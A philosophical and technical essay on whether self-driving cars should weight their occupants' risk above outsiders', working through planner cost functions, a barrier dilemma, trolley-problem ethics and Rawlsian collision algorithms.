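# Should a self-driving car protect its own occupants first? Self-preservation as an objective for machines

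## What it means for a machine to weigh survival

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate without a human driver. Sensors track nearby people and objects, and the software predicts where each will go next. A component called the motion planner then compares possible paths for the next few seconds and picks one. Every path carries some risk, and the choice of path affects who bears it. For example, leaving a cyclist more room when passing makes the cyclist safer but moves the car closer to oncoming traffic, which puts its occupants at greater risk. The software therefore divides risk between the car's occupants and outsiders, meaning everyone else at risk, such as pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles.

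Whether a self-driving car may count its occupants' survival for more than anyone else's is a fairly new question. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, dates the first papers in philosophy and ethics journals to 2014, and those in law reviews to a few years earlier. Much of the debate since then concerns dilemma cases, in which every available manoeuvre seriously endangers someone. Such cases are rare, but milder conflicts occur on ordinary streets. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, describe a Waymo self-driving car that swerved into the next lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it, and nearly crossed into the opposite direction of traffic. The swerve spared the rider but presumably put anyone inside the car at slightly more risk.

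Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, argues that a self-driving car can't always rely on braking or on handing control back to a human. Hard braking can be the more dangerous choice on a wet road or with a truck close behind. Lin also cites simulator experiments in which drivers who had been reading or napping needed up to 40 seconds to regain their grasp of the situation, while a typical accident leaves one or two seconds to react. Engineers therefore have to decide beforehand how the car will respond.

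### Three meanings of "self-preservation"

Writers often describe a self-driving car as protecting "itself", which can mean three different things: protecting the hardware, protecting the occupants, or keeping the controlling software running with its goals unchanged.

Engineering papers regularly treat the car and the people in it as one. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a driving program in a "selfish" mode that counts only the risk to the ego vehicle (the car the software controls), which they describe as "effectively optimizing for self-preservation". Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, considers a vehicle that may have to expose "itself and its passengers" to a small risk to protect other road users. Treating the two as one usually does no harm, because a crash that wrecks the car tends to hurt the people inside.

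But protecting a car's hardware is not always the same as protecting its occupants. Engineers design crumple zones to crush in a crash so that the occupants slow down more gently, which sacrifices the car to protect the people. A driverless taxi on its way to a pick-up has hardware to protect but no occupants. Some planning algorithms explicitly separate the two. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), for example, counts only expected personal injury as harm and excludes property damage.

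The software's survival is separate from that of the car or its occupants. A technician who switches off a parked car, or installs an update that changes how it treats pedestrians, stops or alters the program without damaging the car or hurting anyone. A crash that destroys one car leaves copies of the same program running in the rest of the fleet. Machine self-preservation is a machine's tendency to keep itself intact, running or unmodified, whether or not anyone designed it in. Whether a machine ever has good reason to protect itself in that way is independent of the question of whose life a car should protect.

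### How a motion planner scores a path

Planners differ widely, but the one that Geisslinger and colleagues published shows the usual pattern. The software first generates many candidate paths from the car's current position. It then sorts them into classes by validity, and uses a path that exceeds a set maximum risk only when there is nothing better. It gives each path in the best available class a penalty score, and the car starts to follow the path with the lowest score. A moment later the procedure begins again with new sensor data.

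In normal driving, the cost function combines risk with comfort and progress towards the destination. In a dilemma case, where no valid path is left, it includes only risk, so the way it handles risk matters most there.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, with harm measured from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). The probability comes from predictions of where other road users will move. The harm comes from curves that Geisslinger and colleagues fitted to American crash records, one for people in vehicles and one for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. It depends on impact speed, angle and mass. Mass explains much of the difference in harm between the two parties, because in the formula each party's change of speed equals the closing speed multiplied by the *other* party's share of the combined mass. If a 1,600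 kg car hits a standing 80 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h.

So the planner has a risk figure for each person on each path. To compare paths, it has to combine each path's figures into one number, and the simplest way is to add them.

### The occupant weight

Adding them up raises the question of how much each person's risk should count. The occupant weight, written *w*, is the number by which the software multiplies harm to its own occupants when it multiplies harm to anyone else by 1. Leaving comfort and progress aside, the score of a path is then:

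score = *w* × (sum of probability × severity over occupants) + (sum of probability × severity over outsiders)

The car takes the path with the lowest score. A rule with *w* equal to 1 gives equal weight to occupants and outsiders. A rule with *w* above 1 is a form of occupant priority, and one with *w* below 1 is a form of outsider priority. Each kind of priority also has an absolute form, in which one group always comes first, however much harm the other would suffer.

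Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, built a planner that can be set to different points on this scale. Its "egoistic" setting ignores risk to others, its "altruistic" setting ignores risk to the car (*w* = 0), and its "collective" setting averages the two (*w* = 1). The choice can also change what a car steers towards. Lin points out that if a car must hit one of two vehicles, it should hit the lighter one if it was built to protect its occupants, and the heavier one if it was built to protect outsiders.

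Engineers can use crash data to estimate how likely a given impact is to kill, but not to determine the right value of *w*. As Lin puts it, people have to stipulate the relative weights and ideally agree on them. Every planner of this type has a *w*, because leaving it out of the code has the same effect as setting it to 1. An error in the harm model can also change the effective weight without anyone noticing. If the model doubles every occupant's risk but gets outsiders' risk right, the arithmetic is identical to that of an accurate model with *w* = 2, even though the code contains no rule favouring occupants.

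### The barrier case

An example with illustrative figures shows what the weight does. A pedestrian steps out in front of a car carrying one occupant, too close for the car to stop. The planner can either brake in lane, towards the pedestrian, or swerve into a roadside barrier. Only deaths count, so severity is 1 throughout.

In version one, braking gives the pedestrian a 20% risk of death and the occupant a 0.1% risk. Swerving gives the occupant a 5% risk and the pedestrian none. The scores are:

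- brake: 0.20 + 0.001*w*
- swerve: 0.05*w*

At equal weight, braking scores 0.201 and swerving scores 0.05, so the car swerves. Braking scores lower only when 0.049*w* exceeds 0.20, or when *w* is above about 4.1. With two paths like these, the car swerves if *w* is less than the risk that swerving removes from outsiders divided by the risk it adds for occupants.

Version two changes only the occupant's risk of death from swerving, which rises to 30% because the barrier is more dangerous. At equal weight, braking scores 0.201 and swerving scores 0.30, so the car brakes. It swerves only if *w* is below about 0.67 (0.20 / 0.299).

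| Occupant weight | Version one: brake / swerve | Choice | Version two: brake / swerve | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2005 / 0.025 | swerve | 0.2005 / 0.15 | swerve |
| 1 | 0.201 / 0.05 | swerve | 0.201 / 0.30 | brake |
| 2 | 0.202 / 0.10 | swerve | 0.202 / 0.60 | brake |
| 5 | 0.205 / 0.25 | brake | 0.205 / 1.50 | brake |

In version one, the car avoids the barrier only if it gives its occupants strong priority. Equal weight, outsider priority and a mild occupant priority such as *w* = 2 all send it into the barrier. In version two, the car brakes under occupant priority, equal weight and even a mild outsider priority such as *w* = 0.8, so only a strong outsider priority would change what it does. Someone who saw a car brake in version two could not tell whether it was running occupant priority or equal weight, and would be wrong to conclude from the pedestrian's injuries that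 the manufacturer had put its customers first.

The example also shows why damage to the car should be left out of the score, or at least why anyone who includes it should say so. Suppose engineers added a penalty for wrecked bodywork to the score for swerving in version one. At equal weight, any penalty above 0.151 would make the car brake towards the pedestrian. If the car were empty, swerving would endanger nobody, so only a penalty for damage to the car itself could make it brake, whatever the value of *w*.

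### A large weight and an absolute ranking

In the barrier case, a weight of 5 and an absolute rule of "occupants first" lead to the same choice in both versions. Their choices can differ when one party faces a much greater risk than the other. Suppose the barrier is soft and swerving gives the occupant a 0.11% risk of death, 0.01 percentage points more than braking, while the pedestrian still faces a 20% risk if the car brakes. With a finite weight, the car brakes only if the weight exceeds 2,000. Under the absolute rule, it brakes anyway, and would even if the difference in the occupant's risk were a thousand times smaller. Absolute outsider priority is just as extreme in the other direction, since it accepts near-certain death for the occupant to spare a pedestrian a one-in-a-million risk.

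A car that gives its occupant's life a large but finite weight may still sacrifice the occupant. Lin imagines a car on a cliff road meeting a school bus that is partly in the car's lane and carries 28 children and a driver. Hitting the bus gives each of the 30 people involved, including the car's single occupant, a one-in-three chance of death, while driving off the cliff kills the occupant for certain. Lin therefore compares ten expected deaths with one. The formula above gives a break-even weight of 14.5, so a car programmed to weight its occupant's life ten times as heavily as a child's would still drive off the cliff.

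Mathematicians call an absolute ranking lexicographic, after the dictionary, which compares words by their second letter only when their first letters match. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) note in *Lexicographic Descent* that in general no single score can reproduce such an order, whereas a finite weighted sum permits trade-offs between the levels. For any fixed, finite list of paths, a large enough weight will give the same pick as the ranking, but how large it must be changes from scene to scene, as the jump from 4.1 to 2,000 shows. Estimated risks are long decimals that hardly ever tie, so if a planner strictly minimised occupants' risk first, outsiders' risk would have almost no influence on the path.

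Engineers mostly use rankings to order kinds of rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a system of rules in order of priority for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. It is easy to accept that avoiding a collision should come before keeping to a lane, as it did for the Waymo car and the fallen rider. Ranking people is harder to defend, though Li and Okhrin mention an earlier planner that ranks road users and reduces their collision risk in that order.

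### The trolley problem and its limits as a model

Most popular discussion of these choices borrows from a philosophical puzzle about a tram. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between a track where five men are working and a track where one is. She compared the driver with a judge who can stop a murderous riot, and save five hostages, only by framing and executing an innocent man. Both exchange one life for five, yet most people think the driver should steer towards the one and are appalled by the judge. Judith Jarvis Thomson later named the puzzle the trolley problem. Lillehammer explains in *The Trolley Problem* that the problem, strictly, is to account for the difference between two such verdicts, though many people now use the name for any stylised choice between a few actions with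 fixed outcomes. The versions about cars are trolley problems in this looser sense. In one of Nyholm's examples, five passengers will die against an obstacle unless their car mounts the pavement and kills one pedestrian; in another, there are one passenger and five pedestrians.

One difference between driving and the tram case is that the outcomes of driving are uncertain. Foot acknowledged that in real life the man on the track might find a foothold in the tunnel wall and cling on. She set that uncertainty aside to test a principle about intention, which was reasonable for her purpose but is unsuitable for programming a car. If both deaths in the barrier case are certain, the pedestrian's if the car brakes and the occupant's if it swerves, the break-even weight is exactly 1, and any departure from equal weight decides who dies. With the original probabilities, doubling *w* from 1 to 2 doesn't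 change what the car does in either version of the case. Surveys and thought experiments that fix the outcomes therefore make small differences in weight look more decisive than they would be on a road.

Some philosophers think that comparing self-driving car crashes to trolley problems misleads more than it helps. *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, by Nyholm and Smids, identifies three important differences, which Nyholm's later survey lists as uncertainty, a messier set of morally relevant facts, and questions of responsibility that trolley discussions set aside. Keeling (2019) disagrees. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* rejects four arguments that trolley cases have little or no relevance, including the argument that such cases are "not going to happen". Goodall takes a middle position and, by Nyholm's account, wants to replace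 deterministic trolley cases with an ethics of risk management but still values such thought experiments for stress-testing a proposed rule. The barrier case has roughly the same use.

The other difference is that the tram driver chooses once, in a panic, while a manufacturer sets a rule in advance for many cars. Lin notes that a startled human who swerves badly has the excuse of a split-second reaction, but programmers don't because they aren't under that pressure. A rule's effects also add up across many cars. If a fleet met version one of the barrier case a thousand times, a rule to brake would kill about 200 pedestrians and one occupant, while a rule to swerve would kill about 50 occupants and no pedestrians. In version two, braking would cause the same 201 deaths, and swerving would kill 300 people, all of them occupants.

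## The case for putting occupants first

In October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver-assistance and active-safety systems at Mercedes-Benz, said in an interview at the Paris motor show that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. *Save the driver, says Benz* (Taylor, 2016) quotes his rule for a car that can't save everyone: "Save the one in the car." Taylor took this to apply whether one pedestrian or ten were in danger, which would give occupants absolute priority.

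Von Hugo argued that the car could sacrifice itself (presumably meaning the people in it) for people outside, but "you don't know what happens to them after that", because crashes of this kind tend to be complicated. He would therefore "save the ones you know you can save". He also expected the choice to come up rarely, since 99% of the engineering work went into keeping cars out of such situations.

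Nyholm describes an outcry over von Hugo's remarks, and within two weeks Daimler, then the parent company of Mercedes-Benz, said that the press had misquoted him. In its full statement, printed in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, Daimler denied that programmers or automated systems are "entitled to weigh the value of human lives". It said it had never made a decision in favour of occupants, and that German law would forbid choosing one person over another. The statement withdrew the promise to occupants without offering another rule for dilemma cases. Jalopnik commented that Mercedes had no good answer, since running down pedestrians to protect rich customers sounds monstrous, and few people would buy a car that might kill them to save a stranger.

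Whatever von Hugo's exact words were, his reason has some appeal. Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, found it more broadly compelling than the commercial motive of pleasing buyers.

### Is the occupant easier to save?

In version one of the barrier case, swerving gave the occupant a 5% risk of death and the pedestrian none. Von Hugo's worry is that the pedestrian may not be safe after the swerve, because the car could bounce off the barrier or the next vehicle could hit them. If this leaves the pedestrian with a 5% risk, swerving scores 0.10 at equal weight, which is still better than 0.201 for braking. If the remaining risk is 16%, swerving scores 0.21 and the car brakes. A car that weighs both people's risks equally therefore already protects the occupant when the pedestrian's remaining risk after a swerve is above 15.1%,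 with these figures.

Von Hugo's argument about uncertainty concerns the probabilities, which the planner has counted before it applies any weight, so someone can accept all of it and still set *w* to 1. The argument can also favour outsiders. It may be quite certain that a pedestrian will die if the car hits them at speed, and much less certain how a particular barrier will deform. "Save the ones you know you can save" would then mean saving the pedestrian.

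A better version of the argument concerns errors in the estimates. Suppose the planner measures its occupants' risk accurately but can only estimate outsiders' risk roughly. When a path looks much safer for outsiders, part of the apparent gain will usually be error, so the planner should count only a fraction of it. If that fraction is half, the effect is the same as doubling the weight on occupants' risk. This would be a reason to give occupants a weight of 2 in the code, but only to correct for measurement error, and the rule would still give everyone's true risk equal weight. Better sensors would bring the weight back towards 1, and a planner that was worse at judging its occupants' risk than outsiders' would need a weight below 1.

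The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick made a similar argument, which Samuel Scheffler quotes in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1994). Sidgwick thought that people do more good by looking after themselves because they know their own needs best. Scheffler points out that, on this view, people should still always do what is best overall, and looking after themselves is often the best way to do it. To justify a weight above 1, an argument has to show that a person may prefer their own life even when that is worse overall.

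### Delegated self-preservation

Scheffler argues for an "agent-centred prerogative", a permission to give one's own interests more weight than other people's, within limits. He argues that people care about their own lives and projects out of proportion to how much these matter from an impartial standpoint, and that a morality that ignored this would cut people off from what they care about most.

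He also says how the permission works. A person may choose an outcome that is worse overall as long as it isn't too much worse, compared with what the better outcome would cost them. Applied to risks, with *M* for the factor by which the overall loss may exceed the personal cost, the condition is:

overall harm of the worse option − overall harm of the better option ≤ *M* × (extra harm to oneself from the better option)

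For a human driver in version one of the barrier case, braking is worse overall by 0.201 − 0.05 = 0.151, but swerving would add 0.049 to the driver's own risk of death. The driver may therefore brake if *M* is at least about 3.1. The occupant weight that leads to the same choice is 4.1. The two numbers always differ by 1 because the overall totals already include the driver's risk once.

Scheffler doesn't say how large the factor should be. He also leaves open whether some sacrifices are so great that no one is ever morally required to make them, however much others stand to lose. If certain death is such a sacrifice, the prerogative comes close to absolute priority in the worst cases. Otherwise it supports a finite weight.

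The argument for cars adds that people may have others do for them what they may do for themselves. Kamm (2013) gives this some support in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, where she thinks a threatened person's close friend or bodyguard may sometimes do for that person what the person would be allowed to do alone, even if a neutral stranger should not. Nyholm reports a similar idea about machines from Jason Millar, who argues that a car should work as a "proxy" for its user's ethical outlook. On this argument, if I may protect my own life in a way that does some harm to others, my car may do the same for me.

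This form of the argument has a limit, because people can't delegate a permission they don't have. How far the argument extends therefore depends on what a person in a moving car is permitted to do to stay alive.

### Refusing to die and killing someone else

Supporters of putting occupants first might turn to Judith Thomson's 2008 paper "Turning the Trolley", which defends a person's right not to sacrifice themselves. Thomson imagines a bystander at a switch as a runaway trolley heads for five people. The bystander can do nothing, turn the trolley onto one other person, or turn it onto themselves. She holds that morality doesn't require the bystander to die for the five. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *The Trolley Non-Problem?* quotes her further view that being too willing to do so is "a sign of a serious moral defect".

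But Thomson also says that although the bystander may refuse to die, they may not turn the trolley onto the other person instead. She argues that someone who wants to do a good deed should make the sacrifice themselves, and compares the bystander with a person who steals money to give to Oxfam because they would rather not give their own.

Thomson describes a car whose brakes have failed, with five people in the road ahead. The driver can carry on and kill the five, steer right and kill one person, or steer left and die. Taking both hands off the wheel would still count as killing the five, because the driver "cannot at all plausibly insist that he merely lets them die". According to Kamm, Thomson concludes that a driver who can save the five by dying has a duty to do so, although a bystander doesn't. This is very close to the barrier case, except that Thomson's outcomes are certain and five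 people are in the road. Her paper therefore gives little support for putting occupants first when their own car threatens other people.

The main objection to delegated self-preservation is that permission to refuse a sacrifice differs from permission to impose one on someone else, and Scheffler's formula doesn't separate them. He accepts that refraining from harm usually requires less sacrifice than helping, so morality can demand it more often, but when both require the same sacrifice, his theory treats them alike. The formula that lets a swimmer keep their own lifebelt would also let them pull one off somebody else, if the numbers were the same. Anyone who finds that unacceptable needs a separate rule against harming, and that rule would cover many of the cases where giving occupants a high weight changes what a car does.

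Kamm doesn't accept all of Thomson's reasoning. She thinks people may sometimes impose harms on others that they wouldn't accept themselves. For example, she thinks one may put a shield around five people even though it will deflect the trolley towards a sixth, and even if one wouldn't have done so had it deflected the trolley towards oneself. For Kamm, what people may do depends on how the harm comes about. She thinks a person in a trolley's path may duck, run away or raise a shield, even if five others die as a result, but may not stop the trolley with a bomb whose blast will kill five bystanders.

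Her distinctions carry over to driving fairly well. Suppose a lorry is sliding towards a self-driving car, and a cyclist is behind the car. If the car moves out of the way and the lorry hits the cyclist, the occupant has done something like ducking. If the car escapes by mounting the pavement and hitting a pedestrian, the case looks more like the bomb, because the occupant's own vehicle kills the pedestrian. In the barrier case the occupant has an even weaker justification, since nothing threatens them until the car turns away from the pedestrian.

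If the probabilities and severities are the same, the planner described earlier gives the same score to swerving away from a lorry and driving into a pedestrian, whatever the value of *w*. So even if the argument from delegated self-preservation succeeds, I think it supports only a permission to avoid dangers that come from elsewhere, not a general occupant weight.

A defender could reply that the occupant of a self-driving car isn't its driver and may even be asleep, so Thomson's strict duty may not apply to them. That seems right, but it doesn't help the defender's case much, because someone else must then be responsible for where the car goes, which leads to the other main objection.

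### The programmer is in no danger

People excuse a great deal in someone who is about to die, partly because that person is afraid and has little time. Lin noted that programmers don't have this excuse. Scheffler's prerogative rests on the idea that people's own lives matter specially to them, which doesn't depend on fear or haste. But it doesn't apply to an engineer choosing a number months before any accident either, because the engineer isn't in the car and nobody is in danger yet.

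I don't think this defeats the argument by itself. Kamm's bodyguard isn't in danger either, and may still take sides. But the objection does show that programmers have no prerogative of their own here and must rely on that of the occupants, whom they have never met and who may not want to use it. Scheffler's prerogative is a permission, so a person is always free to do what is best overall instead. A factory setting with a high *w* makes that choice for all occupants, though each might make it either way.

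The case for putting occupants first depends heavily on whether a carmaker is more like a bodyguard or an impartial bystander. Kamm thinks a person may protect themselves with a shield that sends a trolley towards five others who were not in danger, but an impartial bystander should not give them that shield. A company that sells or operates cars needs some special relationship with the occupants before it may take their side.

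### The carrier's duty to its passengers

A carrier's relationship with its passengers may justify putting occupants first. A robotaxi company takes its passengers' money and controls the vehicle, and the passengers can't steer or brake. Courts in many American states have long required common carriers, such as railways and bus companies, to take greater care of their passengers than the ordinary care people owe to strangers.

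Other professions have similar duties. A doctor may spend an afternoon on one patient while a stranger across town needs help more. A lawyer isn't expected to give the other side's interests the same weight as the client's. If doctors and lawyers may favour the people in their care, perhaps a robotaxi company should favour its passengers.

But these duties have fairly clear limits. Kamm discusses a standard case in which a doctor could save five dying patients by killing one healthy person for their organs. Nearly everyone thinks this would be wrong, so even a duty to five patients doesn't justify killing someone else. The duty of confidentiality is limited too. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom their patient seriously threatens. The American Bar Association's model rules let lawyers break a client's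 confidence to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury.

The most promising comparison for defenders of occupant priority is with a lawyer, who often makes someone else worse off by winning a case. People tolerate this largely because the other side can have a lawyer too and a judge decides between them. A pedestrian has no software acting on their behalf, and no neutral party decides between them and the car's occupants.

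Taking more care is also different from shifting risk to others. A railway that inspects its brakes twice as often pays for the extra safety itself, while a planner that raises its occupant weight increases the risk to people outside the car. Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, argues that companies usually do good by making a product safer for the customer, because most products can become safer without endangering anyone else. Vehicles are an exception. A large SUV protects the people in it but does more harm than an ordinary car to the people it hits, and Berkey suspects that buyers and sellers rarely think about this.

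One of Berkey's examples shows how far a carrier's duty would have to stretch. A self-driving SUV comes upon a small car stopped across its lane, with a driver and a passenger inside, and has three options:

- It can stay in its lane, which will almost certainly kill the small car's passenger and will probably leave its own occupant with a minor injury.
- It can swerve into a concrete wall, which gives its occupant a 2% risk of death and a 30% risk of serious injury but spares everyone else.
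- It can cross to the far shoulder, which gives its occupant a 90% chance of avoiding any injury. But there is a 70% chance that an oncoming truck will hit the small car, and if it does, a 90% chance that both people in the small car will die.

If only deaths count, the SUV should choose the wall unless its occupant's life is weighted more than about 50 times as heavily as another person's (one expected death against 0.02). Under absolute priority, it would cross to the shoulder, the safest path for its occupant, causing about 1.26 expected deaths (0.7 × 0.9 × 2). It is hard to think of any duty to a passenger, patient or client that would require this.

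Berkey concludes that no company should be the first to sell cars that systematically favour their occupants. Once one company has done so, Berkey thinks its competitors are probably free to follow, since holding back would no longer change how risk is distributed on the road. This is a surprisingly weak barrier, because it depends largely on no company moving first.

The carrier's duty does seem to support two more modest claims. It could require a car to protect its passenger when the scores are equal, and it forbids the company to trade passengers' safety for its own benefit. Scheffler suggests that someone who has taken on an obligation may ordinarily neglect it for the general good but not for their own advantage. A robotaxi company that lowered *w* because injured pedestrians cost it more in court than injured passengers would violate its duty to the people it carries. The duty applies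 less clearly to a privately owned car, whose manufacturer has sold a product and isn't carrying anyone.

### Stepping into the road on purpose

The last argument is about misuse. If people know that a car will swerve into a barrier to spare a pedestrian, someone who wants to hurt its occupants can step into the road to make it crash. Human drivers swerve too, but their reactions vary, whereas thousands of cars running the same program would all react the same way.

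How much harm an attacker could do depends on how much weight the car gives to the safety of people outside it. Under absolute outsider priority, even a tiny risk to someone outside outweighs the occupant's life, so an attacker could cause a fatal crash without being in any real danger. The argument is strongest against this rule, and it seems to me a good reason to reject it.

An attacker can do less if the car gives its occupant and other people equal weight. In version one of the barrier case, a person who steps out can still force a 5% risk of death on the occupant. In version two, where hitting the barrier would give the occupant a 30% risk, the car brakes and puts the attacker at risk instead. But a large enough group can make the car swerve at any finite occupant weight. If five people step out together, each with a 20% risk of death if the car brakes, braking scores 1.001 at equal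 weight and swerving scores 0.30, so the car swerves. It would brake only if the occupant's weight were above about 3.3, or about 6.7 with ten people.

A cap would deal with this more directly. Engineers could give everyone equal weight but forbid any manoeuvre that adds more than, say, 10 percentage points to an occupant's risk of death to protect people outside. The car would still swerve in version one, but in version two it would brake however many people stood in the road. This is a limited form of occupant priority, since it changes the car's choice only when the added risk to an occupant would be large. It wouldn't deter pranksters from standing in front of a robotaxi to hold it up, because they rely on the car's readiness to stop, which has little to do with *w*.

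A camera can't reliably tell an attacker from a child running after a ball, so a cap, or any other rule designed to defeat attackers, can also kill people who aren't attackers. Braking in version two when there are ten people in the road would kill two of them on average, whether or not they were attackers. The better the rule deters attackers, the fewer of the people it kills will be attackers.

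## The case for counting everyone equally

When only deaths count and its risk estimates are right, a car that gives everyone equal weight kills fewer people than a car with any other setting, because it picks the path with the fewest expected deaths. With an occupant weight of *w* = 5, a car accepts up to five expected deaths outside it to prevent one inside, and with *w* = 0.5 it accepts up to two inside to prevent one outside. In version one of the barrier case, a weight of 5 lowers the occupant's risk by 4.9 percentage points and raises the pedestrian's by 20.

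The gain probably extends beyond emergencies. In large-scale simulations, Tolksdorf and colleagues found that a car that took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk itself could cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. These percentages have different baselines, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but the overall risk in the scene also fell.

Nyholm points out that someone who cares only about total deaths might still recommend occupant priority, if people would otherwise refuse to ride in self-driving cars and keep driving themselves. Suppose that over some distance human drivers would kill 100 people, self-driving cars that weigh everyone equally would kill 20, and self-driving cars that put occupants first would kill 22. Occupant priority then saves lives overall if it raises self-driving cars' share of the traffic from 40% to just over 41%. The figures are invented, but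 the pattern is fairly general. If dilemma cases are rare, total deaths depend much more on how many people switch to self-driving cars than on how much extra weight the cars give their occupants.

Berkey accepts that if the only alternative were today's roads, it would be better to make everyone safer, even unfairly. He doubts that this is the real choice, because buyers who understood how much safer self-driving cars were should be willing to use ones that give everyone's safety equal weight. That prediction could be wrong. Even then, the safety argument would justify giving occupants priority only as a sales incentive, for as long as sales needed one, and wouldn't show that occupants are owed priority.

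### Choosing without knowing who you will be

A passenger could accept all of this and still ask why they should care about the total. One answer appeals to their own interests. The philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", where they didn't know what place in society they would have. Psychologists have since used versions of this in experiments. According to *Original position arguments*, the economist John Harsanyi held that people in complete ignorance should treat every outcome as equally likely and choose whatever has the best expected result.

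Applied to a car, this leads directly to equal weight. Suppose a situation involves *n* people, and a given path exposes them to risks of death *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on up to *r*ₙ. Someone with an equal chance of being any of them has a 1/*n* chance of facing each risk, so on that path:

own risk = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n* = expected deaths / *n*

Because *n* is the same for every path, the path with the fewest expected deaths is also the safest for the person choosing. In version one of the barrier case, someone who might be either the occupant or the pedestrian faces a 10.05% risk if the car brakes and 2.5% if it swerves, so they would want it to swerve. In version two the risks are 10.05% and 15%, so they would want it to brake. A car at *w* = 1 makes these choices. One term in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner computes the same average risk by dividing the total risk by the number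 of road users.

The derivation assumes only a person who wants to survive and has an equal chance of being anyone involved, so it doesn't require anyone to be generous. To include injuries, the severity scale would have to reflect how much people mind each injury compared with death, which is harder to establish than it looks from the arithmetic.

### Protecting whoever would fare worst

Rawls, by contrast, thought that people behind the veil would play safe and choose the arrangement under which the worst-off person does best, a rule known as maximin (short for "maximise the minimum"). The philosopher Derek Leben turned this into a procedure for cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The car estimates each person's probability of survival on each path, then takes the path where the lowest probability is highest.

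Leben's rule is as impartial as equal weight, since it ignores who is inside the car, but it can lead to a different manoeuvre. Suppose a second pedestrian steps out in version two of the barrier case:

| Manoeuvre | Risk to each pedestrian | Risk to the occupant | Expected deaths | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brake | 20% | 0.1% | 0.401 | 20% |
| swerve | 0% | 30% | 0.300 | 30% |

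A car that minimises total expected deaths swerves, because swerving means 0.300 expected deaths and braking means 0.401. Leben's car brakes, because nobody then faces a risk above 20%. It would still brake with ten pedestrians in the road, even though braking would then mean two expected deaths. Here the rule happens to protect the occupant, but if each pedestrian's risk rose to 31%, the car would swerve into the barrier.

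*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a summary of Leben's article, gives a starker case. Four pedestrians each have a 5% chance of surviving if the car brakes, and its one passenger has a 1% chance if it swerves into a wall. Anyone the car avoids has a 99% chance. The algorithm brakes, although this leads to about 3.8 expected deaths and swerving would lead to about 1.0. If the 5% and the 1% were swapped, it would swerve. A difference of four percentage points in survival therefore decides whether the car endangers one person or four, and planners are unlikely to have estimates that precise.

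Leben has two replies to the charge that too many people die under maximin. The first is that people who didn't know which of the five they would be might prefer it. The second is that any moral rule a machine follows consistently will sometimes give results that seem wrong. That is true, but it is equally true of every rival rule, so it can't be a reason to prefer maximin.

The first reply depends on how much the veil hides. Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, compares two ways of distributing goods among six people: everyone gets 10 units, or one person gets 120 and the rest get nothing. Someone with an equal chance of being each person expects 10 units from the equal split and 20 from the gamble, so by Harsanyi's reasoning they should choose the gamble. Leben grants that this is correct if people know how many will end up in each position, but he wants a "thick" veil that hides those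 numbers too. The five losers might then be five million, so nobody can work out the odds, and maximin looks like the prudent choice.

The book also changes how the rule deals with ties. Suppose a car must either let five people die or kill one, with those deaths certain and everyone else unharmed. The 2017 algorithm sets aside all the tied worst outcomes together, which leaves nothing to compare, so it picks at random. The revised rule, called leximin, sets aside one death on each side and compares what remains. Four deaths are left on one side and none on the other, so the car saves the five.

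This brings the rule closer to minimising the total, but only when the worst risks are exactly equal. If the single person's death is certain and each of the five has a 99% risk, leximin protects the single person, and the expected number of deaths is 4.95 instead of one. Exact ties are so rare on a real road that the number of people in danger would hardly ever affect the choice. Leben predicts that a car that added up harms would have fewer collisions overall, while one that avoided the worst harm might have fewer fatal ones. He suggests testing this in a simulation with millions of interactions, which seems the right way to find out.

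### Keeling's objections

In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Keeling (2017) argues that there is reason to reject Leben's answer. According to Nyholm, Keeling objects that Leben misreads how Rawls would reason about collisions, and that it isn't rational for someone behind the veil of ignorance to choose this algorithm.

Keeling has a good case on how to read Rawls. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, and he recommended maximin for unusual conditions, in which people can't judge how likely the outcomes are, can secure a minimum they would be content with, and might otherwise end up with something intolerable. A dilemma case fits these conditions badly, because the planner has estimates of the probabilities and the "secure minimum" in the example above is a one-in-five chance of being killed. Other writers have taken quite different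 ideas from Rawls. Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, start from the fact that citizens of liberal democracies hold reasonable but incompatible moral views. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) derives a right to as much safety as is compatible with other people's, with any differences benefiting those most at risk.

The objection about rationality matters more, because a rule based on a poor reading of Rawls could still be a good one for cars. If one path gives a single person a 30% risk of death and the other gives each of 100 people a 29% risk, Leben's algorithm takes the second. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 101 people would raise their own risk from about 0.3% to about 29% by choosing that path, which is a strange thing for a self-interested person to do.

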